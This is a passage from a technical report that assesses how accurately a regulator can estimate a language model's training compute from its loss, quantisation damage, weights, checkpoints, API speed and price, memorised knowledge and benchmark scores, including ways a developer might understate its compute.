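A longer training run makes a model better at predicting text, so an inspector might measure how well the model predicts and estimate D from the result. The usual measure is the loss. At each position in a test text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities, measured in nats. A loss of 1.93 nats means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 15%.

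Researchers have found that a simple formula describes the loss fairly well:

Loss = E + A/P^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. A/P^a is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the loss added by having limited training text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the constants in the 2022 Chinchilla study by fitting the formula to small training runs of over 400 models. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, and refitted the formula to 240 of the runs, obtaining E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

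For 70 billion parameters the size penalty is 0.0815 nats. The predicted losses are then as follows.

| Training tokens (trillion) | Training compute (FLOP) | Data penalty (nats) | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 7.5 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 0.041 | 1.939 |
| 15 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 0.032 | 1.930 |
| 36 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 0.023 | 1.922 |

Halving the tokens from 15 to 7.5 trillion raises the loss by only 0.009 nats, or about half a percent. To go from loss to tokens, we rearrange the formula:

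D = (B / (Loss − E − A/P^a))^(1/b)

If the inspector measures a loss of 1.9303, subtracting E and the size penalty leaves 0.0316, which gives a D of 15 trillion tokens. But a measurement 0.01 nats too low gives 42 trillion, and one 0.01 nats too high gives 7 trillion. Compute then ranges from 3.0 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is no narrower than the range from guessing a typical total. With an error of 0.05 nats, the lower limit on D falls to 1.1 trillion tokens and there is no upper limit, because the remainder after the subtraction can be negative, and no amount of data gives a negative penalty.

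Errors of this size are hard to avoid. Besiroglu and colleagues had to read the original losses off the colours in a published chart, which is accurate only to about 0.01 nats. The Chinchilla runs used at most 500 billion tokens, so applying the formula to 15 trillion means extrapolating 30-fold. The choice of constants matters even more. With DeepMind's original constants, a loss of 1.9303 implies 1.1 trillion tokens rather than 15 trillion. The original fit was faulty, but good fits can also disagree widely. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for alternative constants that fit each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard method's constants. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, the alternatives differed by between 14-fold and 146-fold in the compute implied by the same target loss.

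Loss per token also depends on how long the tokens are. Zhang, Tong and colleagues measured how three models split text into tokens. On English web pages, Qwen3.8's tokens average 4.43 bytes and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash's average 4.68. If two models predicted the same text equally well, the one using MiniMax's tokens would have a loss per token about 6%, or 0.11 nats, higher than the one using Qwen's. That difference is twelve times the effect of halving D. An inspector can correct for this by measuring loss per byte, but E, A and B also depend on the text. A model trained on more code and less web text will have a different loss on web pages, even if the total number of training tokens is the same.

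Erben and colleagues suggest using such scaling laws in reverse to infer compute from performance, but nobody appears to have tested this by recovering an unknown D from a finished model's loss. A regulator could reduce the errors by training its own small models with the developer's data, tokens and design, and fitting the constants to those models. That would require the developer's help, and a regulator with that help could ask for the logs instead.

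### Damage from quantisation

Quantisation rounds a model's weights so that each takes up fewer bits, typically four instead of sixteen, which makes the model slightly worse. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports that this damage grows with the length of training, and proposes using it to measure how thoroughly a developer has trained a model. The paper suggests this is because weights still change a lot early in training, so small errors in them do little harm. Later the weights settle, and the model's performance comes to depend on their exact values.

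The experiment used Pythia, a family of research models with public checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training). The researchers took 20 checkpoints from each of six model sizes, covering training up to 206 billion tokens, and rounded the weights to two, three and four bits. The resulting rise in loss grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and was smaller for larger models.

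This would be a very useful check if it held for today's models. For a 70-billion-parameter model rounded to four bits, the fitted law predicts damage of 0.2 nats at 17 trillion tokens and 0.3 nats at 32 trillion. That 0.1-nat difference is more than fifteen times the change in ordinary loss over the same range. An inspector with the weights could do the rounding without the developer's help. The measurement also compares a model with itself, so differences in tokens and test text matter much less. The researchers got almost identical results on two test sets.

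But the damage may depend more on how training ended than on how long it lasted. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, tracked the damage through the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. After an early rise, the damage stayed roughly level for about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the developer lowered the learning rate. They also trained a small model of their own and lowered the learning rate at several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. The damage afterwards was about the same each time.

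They think the earlier experiment confounded the two causes, because the learning rate in the Pythia runs fell as the token count rose. Their controlled tests used very small models, so the tests don't rule out some effect of training length in large ones. They also found that averaging several checkpoints reduces the damage, as do some kinds of later training. A developer could use these steps to make a long run look shorter, and might take them anyway for ordinary engineering reasons.

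Both groups worked with models whose token counts were public. Nobody appears to have used quantisation damage to estimate a hidden token count, so there is no measured error factor for such an estimate.

### Statistics of the weight matrices

Most of a model's weights are arranged in large matrices. The spectrum of a matrix is a list of numbers measuring how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. Before training, the weights are random and the spectrum has a known shape. Training adds a tail of large values, which often follows a power law whose exponent falls as training continues. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) describes a theory in which the exponent is above 6 early in training and later between 6 and 2. Under this theory, a value of 2 means a layer is optimally trained, and a value below 2 suggests overfitting.

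In theory, every well-trained network should end with an exponent near the same value, whatever its data or design. Developers who use 15 trillion or 36 trillion tokens both train their models well, so their models' exponents could be almost the same. This is a reason to doubt that the exponent can show how much training a model received, even if it falls steadily with training.

Experiments also give little support for estimating training compute from weights. *Diffract* (2026) tracked the overall size of the weight matrices in language models during training and found that it peaked at around 100 billion tokens and then declined. The same size can therefore match two token counts, and the peak comes at less than a hundredth of the totals in the table, too early to help check them. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) found that a parameter describing the tail rose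 during training in two Pythia models but stayed mostly fixed in an image-recognition network. In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025), the tail also changed with the batch size, the number of examples that the network processes before each adjustment. This research aims to explain or predict how good a model is, and none of it has tested whether spectra can be used to estimate tokens or compute.

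Zhang, Tong and colleagues came closer to measuring what a model was trained on by examining the embedding tables of four models. Each table contains rows that training can never change, such as the padding at the end, and these show what an untouched row looks like. Thirteen of the byte values that the models can represent never occur in valid text, and in all four models the rows for exactly those thirteen were untouched. For the other rows, a row's length roughly indicates how common its token was in training. For Qwen3.8-27B, the frequency estimated this way was within a factor of 4 of an independent estimate from public text.

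But this method measures a token's share of the training text, such as two occurrences in every thousand tokens. To turn shares into counts, the researchers had to use the 36 trillion figure from Qwen3. A model's vocabulary has the same limitation. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) use it in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* to estimate the proportions of a hidden dataset with average errors of about 3%, but proportions don't show the dataset's size or how many times the developer trained on it.

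The padding rows might also give a rough indication of how long a model was trained. Many developers shrink all the weights very slightly at each training step, a practice called weight decay. If that includes the embedding table, a row that nothing else changes will have shrunk by an amount that depends on the number of steps. To convert the shrinkage into a number of tokens, an inspector would need the row's starting size, the rate of decay, the learning rates and the number of tokens per step. These would have to come from the developer, and no one seems to have tried this method. A developer could also erase the evidence by setting the unused rows to zero, and in MiniCPM5-2B those rows do contain only zeros.

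It is still unclear how much more the weights might reveal. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) shows that they contain enough information to pick out a good substitute for the data used in fine-tuning, a short final stage of training. According to the paper, how much one can learn about training data from open weights is still unknown.

### Saved checkpoints and training transcripts

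A developer can prove its token count much more convincingly by handing over checkpoints from the whole run, along with a transcript that records the data, its order and the settings for each stretch of training. The inspector picks some stretches, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each and checks whether the result matches the checkpoint at the end. Computer scientists call such a record a proof of learning or a proof of training data. The first checkpoint has to be a random starting point and the last has to match the released model, so the developer must account for everything in between.

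Repeating the training between two checkpoints takes much less compute than repeating the whole run. Suppose a developer reports training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens and submits a checkpoint for every 150 billion. Each stretch between checkpoints would have taken 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1% of the total. A thousand H100 chips at 40% utilisation could repeat one stretch in about two days. With everything needed to resume training, the hundred checkpoints would take up roughly 100 terabytes, which is not much for a company that trains models this large.

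Suppose the true total was 36 trillion tokens. If the developer spread the missing training evenly, each stretch declared as 150 billion tokens would actually contain 360 billion, and repeating any one of them should reveal the discrepancy. The developer would be harder to catch if it submitted 99 genuine stretches and one false one that concealed the last 21 trillion tokens. An inspector who repeated a single stretch at random would have only a 1% chance of picking the false one. The inspector should therefore also repeat the stretches in which the weights changed most, since the concealed training should make the change in the false stretch unusually large.

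A repeated stretch of training will not match the original exactly, because different chips and software round numbers differently. The inspector therefore has to allow some tolerance, which a forger could try to exploit. The forger might also invent training data that pushes the weights towards those of the released model, so the inspector has to examine the data too, and that data may be the developer's most valuable secret.

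If the record passes, the error in D is close to zero and the formula gives the main run's compute to within several percent. No one appears to have tried this on a model near the legal thresholds. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues could study hundreds of intermediate checkpoints because the developers of OLMo 2, SmolLM3, Apertus and several other models had published them, but most open-weight releases include only the final weights. If a developer has deleted its checkpoints, the inspector cannot reconstruct them from the finished model.

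## How closely can compute be estimated through an API?

The developers of most of the largest models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API. A tester can observe the speed, price and content of the tokens and, with some providers, the probabilities the model assigned to them. These observations provide some evidence of the model's size but very little of how long the developer trained it. A tester estimating compute through an API therefore has to guess the number of training tokens, as a tester with the weights does, and also has to estimate the number of parameters.

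In 2024, researchers recovered the width of some closed models from their API outputs, but width alone does not determine the number of parameters. Most size estimates instead rely on speed, price or how much a model has memorised.

### From speed to size

To produce a token, the chips have to read every active weight from memory. Their memory bandwidth, the amount of data they can read per second, therefore limits how fast a model of a given size can run. If the chips can together read B bytes a second, each weight takes up w bytes and a user receives s tokens a second, then

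P ≤ B / (w × s)

where P is the number of active parameters. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes (trillion bytes) a second, so a server with eight of them reads about 27. Suppose the provider stores each weight in 8 bits, or one byte, and a tester receives 100 tokens a second. The chips then have time to read about 270 billion bytes per token, so the model has at most about 270 billion active parameters.

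The tester measures only the 100 tokens a second and has to guess the rest, and other reasonable guesses give very different limits. The provider may use newer chips, such as Nvidia's B200, which reads about 8 terabytes a second. It may also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts three tokens per pass on average, the chips read its weights only a third as often.

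| Assumptions | Upper limit on active parameters at 100 tokens a second (billion) |
|---|---|
| Eight H100s, 16-bit weights | 130 |
| Eight H100s, 8-bit weights | 270 |
| Eight H100s, 4-bit weights | 540 |
| Eight B200s, 8-bit weights | 640 |
| Eight H100s, 8-bit weights, three tokens per pass | 800 |
| Eight B200s, 4-bit weights, three tokens per pass | 3,800 |

Batching adds to the uncertainty. Providers serve many users at once because reading the weights once can then produce a token for each of them. In a mixture-of-experts model, however, different users' tokens pass through different blocks. If 64 users' tokens each picked eight of GLM-5's 256 blocks at random, the chips would have to read about 87% of the blocks at every step. The limit of 270 billion parameters would then apply to nearly the whole model, and a model with GLM-5's proportions would have only about 17 billion active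 parameters. Training on 20 trillion tokens, a typical total for recent open-weight models, would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP with 17 billion active parameters and 3.2 × 10^25 with 270 billion. The same measured speed could therefore come from a model on either side of the European threshold.

Speed is also of little use against a developer that understates its compute, because it gives only an upper limit on the model's size. Such a developer would claim that its model is smaller than it is, and a slow API is consistent with that claim, since a provider can run a small model slowly. High speed could help clear an honest developer. A model with fewer than about 42 billion active parameters probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, but proving that it is that small would require an output of about 640 tokens a second on eight H100s with 8-bit weights.

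### What the price adds

A model's price can narrow the range of its possible sizes if the tester assumes that the provider runs its chips efficiently and charges a normal markup. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour, so eight cost $24. If the eight chips generate 100 tokens a second for one user, they produce 360,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of $67 per million. If they could serve 50 users at once at the same speed, the cost would fall to $1.33 per million. To infer size from price, the tester therefore needs to estimate how many users the provider can serve at each speed.

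Erdil (2024) used such a model, developed at Epoch AI, in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*. OpenAI was then charging $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and $60 for the original GPT-4, and GPT-4o ran at 100 to 150 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size. Erdil assumed that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has not published, and so estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion in total. Erdil thought this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.

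Estimates of a model's size from its price and speed depend heavily on the assumed markup. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ran at about 60 tokens a second. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost and guessed that the model had 400 billion parameters. But a very efficient provider might have broken even serving the original GPT-4 at that price and speed, and GPT-4 was 4.5 times larger by Erdil's figures.

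Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to size. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score dropped five- to tenfold a year, which they attribute to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. A new model that costs a fifth as much as last year's could be smaller, or it could be the same size and cheaper to run. The developer also sets the price, so it could charge less to make a large model look small.

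### Size from memory

A model's answers depend less on the machines that run it. A model can't work out some facts, such as the year a small museum opened, from other knowledge, so it has to store them in its weights. Experiments suggest a model can store about 2 to 4 bits of such knowledge per parameter.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used this to estimate model size. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, though Li later dropped 89 as ambiguous or wrong. The hardest cover topics such as the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Among 93 open-weight models, the share of correct answers rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Li then predicted each model's size from a line fitted to the other 92. Half the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and the 90% range was a factor of 3.2 either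 way, so k = 3.2. Li's estimate for GPT-5.5, which answered 82.6% correctly, is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

A change of one percentage point in the score changes the estimate by about 16%, and a change of ten points changes it by a factor of more than four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, 51.1%, which would make the newer model about 22 times smaller. But at one of the harder levels, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the older model. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. A developer that wanted its model to look small could train it to decline obscure questions, and could plausibly say it was trying to reduce false answers.

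The estimates also depend heavily on how the analyst scores the answers. Li's first version estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. It deducted marks for wrong answers, but the code never let the score for a level fall below zero, which favoured small models that guessed a lot. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, LessWrong users Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) removed that floor and 131 questions they considered ambiguous or wrong, which lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. In reply, Li tried other scoring rules on the same answers, got estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version deducts nothing for wrong answers. Its 3.2-fold range reflects how much open models scatter around the line, but not the uncertainty about the scoring rule. The range is also less reliable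 at GPT-5.5's size, because only two of the models used to fit the line have more than a trillion parameters.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it recalls texts that nearly every developer trains on, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution. The method shows the model short fragments from 37 of these texts and counts how often it supplies the right next word. For 19 dense models, every estimate was within a factor of 2 of the true size. For 16 mixture-of-experts models, the estimates ranged from 20% to 172% of the true total size and were typically a little under half of it. Correcting for this by multiplying every estimate by about two would leave an error factor of about 2.4. Nikolić instead reports cautious lower bounds, which held for all 16 models and ranged from 11% to 86%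 of the true size.

The table compares estimates of total parameters, in billions, for five closed models. The brackets give Nikolić's lower bounds and Li's 90% ranges. Li's figure for GPT-4o comes from converting the model's score of 65.4%.

| Model | Speed and price | Popular texts | Obscure facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 200 | 139 (at least 111) | about 390 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 122 (at least 111) | 2,200 (677–6,900) |
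| GPT-5.4 | – | 163 (at least 111) | 1,100 (334–3,400) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 563 (at least 405) | 766 (240–2,500) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 866 (at least 433) | 1,600 (503–5,100) |

The two memory tests agree within a factor of 2 for the Claude models but differ 18-fold for GPT-4.1. Nikolić's worst underestimate for an open model was about fivefold, and even five times Nikolić's estimate of 122 billion for GPT-4.1 is below Li's range. One possible reason for the gap is that GPT-4.1 almost never declines a question, and lucky guesses raise its score under Li's revised rule. A regulator that had only one of these results would be far too confident in it.

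### From size to compute

Even a good size estimate leaves the number of training tokens unknown. If the errors in P and D are independent, they combine as

log(k_C) = √(log(k_P)² + log(k_D)²)

where k_C, k_P and k_D are the error factors for compute, parameters and tokens. An error factor of 3 for parameters and 5 for tokens gives 7 for compute. Simply multiplying them would give 15, but the two errors are unlikely to be large in the same direction at once. Guessing a typical token total had an error factor of about 3 for open-weight models with published totals. Closed developers may train differently, so 5 is a reasonable allowance.

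With k = 7, an understatement is detectable only if it is about 19-fold or more, such as a declaration of just under 10^25 FLOP for a model that used 1.9 × 10^26. Even then, the check works only if the developer understated the parameter count, because a guessed token total can't reveal understated tokens.

For mixture-of-experts models, the estimate of total parameters also has to be converted to active parameters. The formula for training compute uses the active count, but Li found that the total predicts a model's knowledge considerably better. In eleven open mixture-of-experts models, the total was between 6 and 31 times the active count, typically about 15. Dividing the estimated total by 15 gives the active count with an error factor of about 2.5. Combining this with the error factors of 3.2 for Li's estimate of the total and 5 for the tokens makes k about 9 and the detectable understatement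 about 27-fold.

If GPT-5.5 has typical proportions, Li's estimate implies about 310 billion active parameters. With 20 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing and multiplying this by k = 9 gives a range from 4 × 10^24 to 3.4 × 10^26, which includes both the European and the American thresholds.

Epoch AI sorts the estimates in its database into its three error bands according to how much each one rests on assumptions:

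- "Confident" (k = 3) covers figures that the developer reported directly or that need only a minor assumption, such as a utilisation between 30% and 50%.
- "Likely" (k = 10) covers larger gaps. For one medical model, the developers named the chip and the training time but not the number format, which could change the compute fourfold.
- "Speculative" (k = 31) covers estimates based almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported quantities. GPT-4 is in this band, although Epoch AI could draw on secondhand reports of its hardware and training time.

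The label reflects whichever of a model's compute, size and dataset figures is least certain, so a compute estimate may be better than its label suggests. Epoch AI's documentation doesn't list how many closed frontier models are in each band, but a model whose developer has disclosed no size, data or hardware would be very unlikely to meet the criteria for "Confident". If such a model is "Speculative", its developer could understate the model's compute almost 180-fold before a check based on the estimate was likely to reveal it. The k of 7 to 9 for an API estimate would put it in the "Likely" band, which may be too optimistic given how much the memory tests disagree.

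### Is the API serving the declared model?

These estimates assume that the tester is querying the model the developer declared. A developer could send a regulator's queries to a smaller model than the one its paying customers use. It could also give an inspector the weights of a different model from the one it sells.

Researchers have mostly studied a commercial version of this problem, in which a company reselling access to a model secretly substitutes a cheaper one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave outputs that did not match Meta's published weights. Such a mismatch does not prove that a developer misreported training compute, because the host may have rounded the weights to save money. Rounding can also be hard to detect. In an experiment in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), one kind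 of question revealed a switch from 16-bit to 4-bit weights in 42% of answers, but another kind did so in only 6%, which is about the false-alarm rate.

A regulator that has the weights can run the model itself and compare its behaviour with the API's. The test in *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how unlikely the claimed model would be to give each API answer. It corrects for shifts that affect all the answers, such as a different temperature (a setting for how random the output is), then counts the answers that still look too unlikely. On 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a provider had replaced 10% of its answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests costing less than 16 cents in total.

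A developer that recognises the regulator's queries could still answer them with the model whose weights it handed over. For this reason, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* to avoid recognisable query patterns. However, their test never detected the 10% substitution in *API-TAIL*'s comparison. The regulator would also have to repeat its checks, because a provider can change what it serves without changing the model's name, as *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out.

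Without the weights, a tester can only compare one endpoint with another. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) does this for 16 models by taking a fingerprint from a reference endpoint and checking whether a reseller's answers match it. This can expose a dishonest reseller, but the developer of a closed model also controls the reference endpoint. A regulator could still check whether its own account and an ordinary customer's get the same model. Li found that when two endpoints with the same weights both get an obscure question wrong, they typically give the same wrong answer 30% to 55% of the time, while models from different companies almost never do.

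Two releases of the same size are harder to tell apart. *API-TAIL* detected a substitution only 7% of the time when Qwen3.6-27B, run by its own developer with ordinary settings, supplied a quarter of the answers in place of Qwen3.8-27B. Such releases can differ in training compute by a factor of two, as Kimi K2 and K2.5 do. Their developer, Moonshot, could in principle have sold access to K2.5 while giving an inspector the weights of K2. That would replace every answer, which should be easier to detect than replacing a quarter of them, but a regulator would first need to test this on pairs of models that differ mainly in how long their developer trained them.

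## How closely do benchmark scores reveal training compute?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Anyone who can send questions to a model can measure its score without knowing its size or the length of its training. The score reflects both, because increasing either tends to raise it.

More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and models with a lower loss tend to answer more benchmark questions correctly. An analyst can therefore plot scores against compute for models whose compute is public, fit a curve, and use it to estimate a new model's compute from its score.

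### Reading a score backwards

Epoch AI measured how scores on two benchmarks rise with training compute. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions, and MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems from a collection of competition mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did no better than guessing, which gives 25%. Some did worse because they handled the question format incorrectly. Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rose by around 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5 they rose by around 17 points, but the scores were much more scattered.

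If scores rise 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a model that scores 12 points above the trend looks as if its developer used ten times the true compute. Six points correspond to a factor of 3.2, and 3.6 points, or about seven questions, to a factor of 2. Repeating the test can change the score by that much. Llama 3 70B's score, for example, had a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

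### How far models stray from the trend

Epoch AI published its data, so we can work out the error factor. Thirteen separately trained models have both a GPQA score and a compute figure of at least 10^24 FLOP. A line with the 12-point slope through the middle of these models passes through 29.4% at 10^24 FLOP. To read a score backwards, we rearrange the equation of that line:

C ≈ 10^24 × 10^((score − 29.4) / 12)

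The table shows the result for six of the models.

| Model | GPQA score | Epoch AI's compute figure (FLOP) | Compute read from the score (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51% | 3.8 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 1.7x too high |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 42% | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6x too low |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 42% | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11x too high |
| Qwen2-72B | 38% | 3.0 × 10^24 | 5.2 × 10^24 | 1.7x too high |
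| Mistral Large | 34% | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 4.5x too low |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 10x too low |

DeepSeek-V2 and Nemotron-4 340B have the same score, although Nvidia used 18 times as much compute as DeepSeek. The line wrongly puts DeepSeek-V2 above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4 below it.

Across all thirteen models, the standard deviation from the line is 7.3 points, or 0.61 orders of magnitude of compute. That gives an error factor of k = 10, or 13 after allowing for the small sample. Some of the scatter comes from the rough compute estimates for GPT-4, Mistral Large and GLM-4. Without these three models, k is 6.5, or 9 with the same allowance. All these figures also depend on Epoch AI's slope being right. A line fitted to the thirteen models alone would rise by only about 4 points per tenfold increase in compute, which would make a score almost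 useless as a guide to compute.

MATH Level 5 scores are a worse guide to training compute. The same calculation for the twelve models with both figures gives k = 25. Qwen2.5-72B scored 58% and Llama 3 70B scored 22%, although their developers used nearly the same compute. Inferring compute from those scores would suggest that Alibaba used about 130 times as much as Meta.

Updating a single model can also change its score a lot. The February 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45% on GPQA Diamond, and the September version scored 58%. On the 12-point slope, that gain corresponds to 12 times the compute. Google probably achieved it mostly through better training methods, since a twelvefold increase would have meant building a new, much larger model.

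With k = 10, a regulator could reliably detect only understatements of 32-fold or more. With k = 25, the figure is about 130-fold.

### Scores near the ceiling

The 12-point slope can't continue indefinitely, because no model can score more than 100%. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, flat at the bottom where the questions are too hard, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. On a simple S-shaped curve, the slope at a score p is proportional to p × (1 − p).

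Suppose such a curve is steepest at a score of 50%, where a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points. At 95%, the same increase adds 2.3 points, or four to five questions on GPQA Diamond. At 99%, it adds about half a point, or one question. A few errors in the answer key would make the result meaningless.

GPQA Diamond was useful in 2024, when the highest score in Epoch AI's data was 70%. OpenAI and Google have since reported scores above 90% for their leading models. A regulator would now need harder tests for those models, and scores on the same tests from models whose compute is public. Some of the models with public compute are too weak to answer the hardest questions.

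### Combining many benchmarks

Using many benchmarks averages out some of the scatter and covers a wider range of ability. To estimate a closed model's training compute from its scores, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, reads a compute estimate from each curve and takes the median. For the leading models of 2024, it fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Llama 3, because it expected the closed models to be efficient too.

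To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimate was 4.6 times the true value for DeepSeek-V2 and 1.1 times for Qwen2-72B. In a harder test, Epoch AI removed the whole Llama 3 family, and the estimates for its three models ranged from half to about three times the true value. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. A reasonable error factor is therefore k = 5, which makes an understatement of about 11-fold detectable.

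That is much better than one benchmark, but not good enough for models near a threshold. The test put both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B above 10^25 FLOP, though both were below it. When Epoch AI searched for models above that threshold, it also could not confidently rule out 22 that it believed were below.

The test may also overstate the method's accuracy, because it covers only models with public compute figures. A regulator would most want to check closed models, whose developers may train more efficiently than any company that publishes such figures. Epoch AI's estimates for closed models can't help settle this, because they were themselves derived from benchmark scores. Epoch AI advises in its documentation that studies of how scores relate to compute should exclude such estimates.

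Another approach is to reduce all the scores to one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assigned each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that

score = S(a × (capability − difficulty))

where S is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1 and a sets how steep it is for that benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. This makes it possible to compare two models that have never taken the same test. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, with regular updates, as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

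To connect capability with compute, Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, the models share the same data and methods and differ mainly in compute. They found that

capability = s × ln(C) + b

where ln is the natural logarithm, s averages 0.168 and b measures how efficiently the developer trained the model. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 0.39 to capability. The same gain could also come from a higher b, and nothing in the scores distinguishes the two. The slope is uncertain as well, since s was 0.18 and 0.20 for the first two generations but only 0.12 for Llama 3.1.

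The index predicts scores fairly well but isn't necessarily a good estimator of compute. OpenAI's o4-mini has a capability of 2.47, while its much larger GPT-4.5 has 2.09. If both had the same b, o4-mini would have used almost ten times as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and thinks o4-mini is probably below 10^25 because it is small. If those figures are right, inferring compute from the index in this way overestimates o4-mini's compute more than 60-fold.

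In their 2024 work on observational scaling laws, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto also reduce many benchmark scores to a few underlying abilities, but they account for this difference in efficiency by letting each family of models convert compute into ability at its own rate. A regulator that knew the compute of several models in a family could then estimate another member's compute more closely. For a closed developer, though, the regulator would also have to trust the developer's declarations for those other models.

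The choice of benchmarks is another source of error, because models specialise. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better than their index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that requires understanding images. A regulator that relied heavily on coding tests would tend to overestimate Anthropic's compute.

### How quickly a reference curve goes out of date

Developers keep learning to get better results from the same training compute, so a curve fitted to last year's models overestimates the compute of this year's. Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro later than the other models whose compute Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores, so Epoch AI declined to estimate its compute this way.

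Alibaba's models show how large the effect can be. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, with 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Seven months later, it released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which did better on a range of benchmarks despite being trained with only about a tenth as much compute. Part of the gain came from training the newer model to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

Researchers disagree about the usual rate of improvement:

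- Earlier work on models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed for a given loss fell about threefold a year. It left out improvements made after the main training run.
- Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold fall each year in the compute needed for a given capability. They subtract the effect of extra compute, using the slope from the Llama models, and attribute the remaining gain to better methods. Their results range from no improvement to 50-fold, mainly because the slope is so uncertain.
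- Tracking the cheapest model to reach each capability level between 2023 and 2025 gives 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the levels. For single levels, the rate ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold.

These estimates partly measure different things. The highest includes gains from reasoning, from training on the outputs of stronger models, and from tuning models to do well on benchmarks. A researcher studying scientific progress might want to exclude some of these gains, but a regulator using benchmark scores to estimate compute can't, because they all raise the scores.

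A regulator can correct for the date, but it doesn't know which rate to use. Suppose the true rate has a 90% chance of lying between threefold and 60-fold a year, and an up-to-date curve has k = 5. If the curve is one year old and the regulator divides its estimate by about 13, the middle of the range, the uncertainty in the rate still adds to the error.

| Age of the reference curve | Overestimate without correction | Error factor after correction | Detectable understatement |
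|---|---|---|---|
| New | none | 5 | 11x |
| Six months | 1.7x to 7.7x | 6 | 15x |
| One year | 3x to 60x | 9 | 28x |
| Two years | 9x to 3,600x | 30 | 170x |

Keeping the curve up to date is hard because it requires trustworthy compute figures for new models, and developers of closed frontier models rarely publish them. A regulator could use the figures developers declare under the law, but some of those might be false. If several developers understated their compute, the curve would show too little compute for a given score, which would help hide each developer's false declaration.

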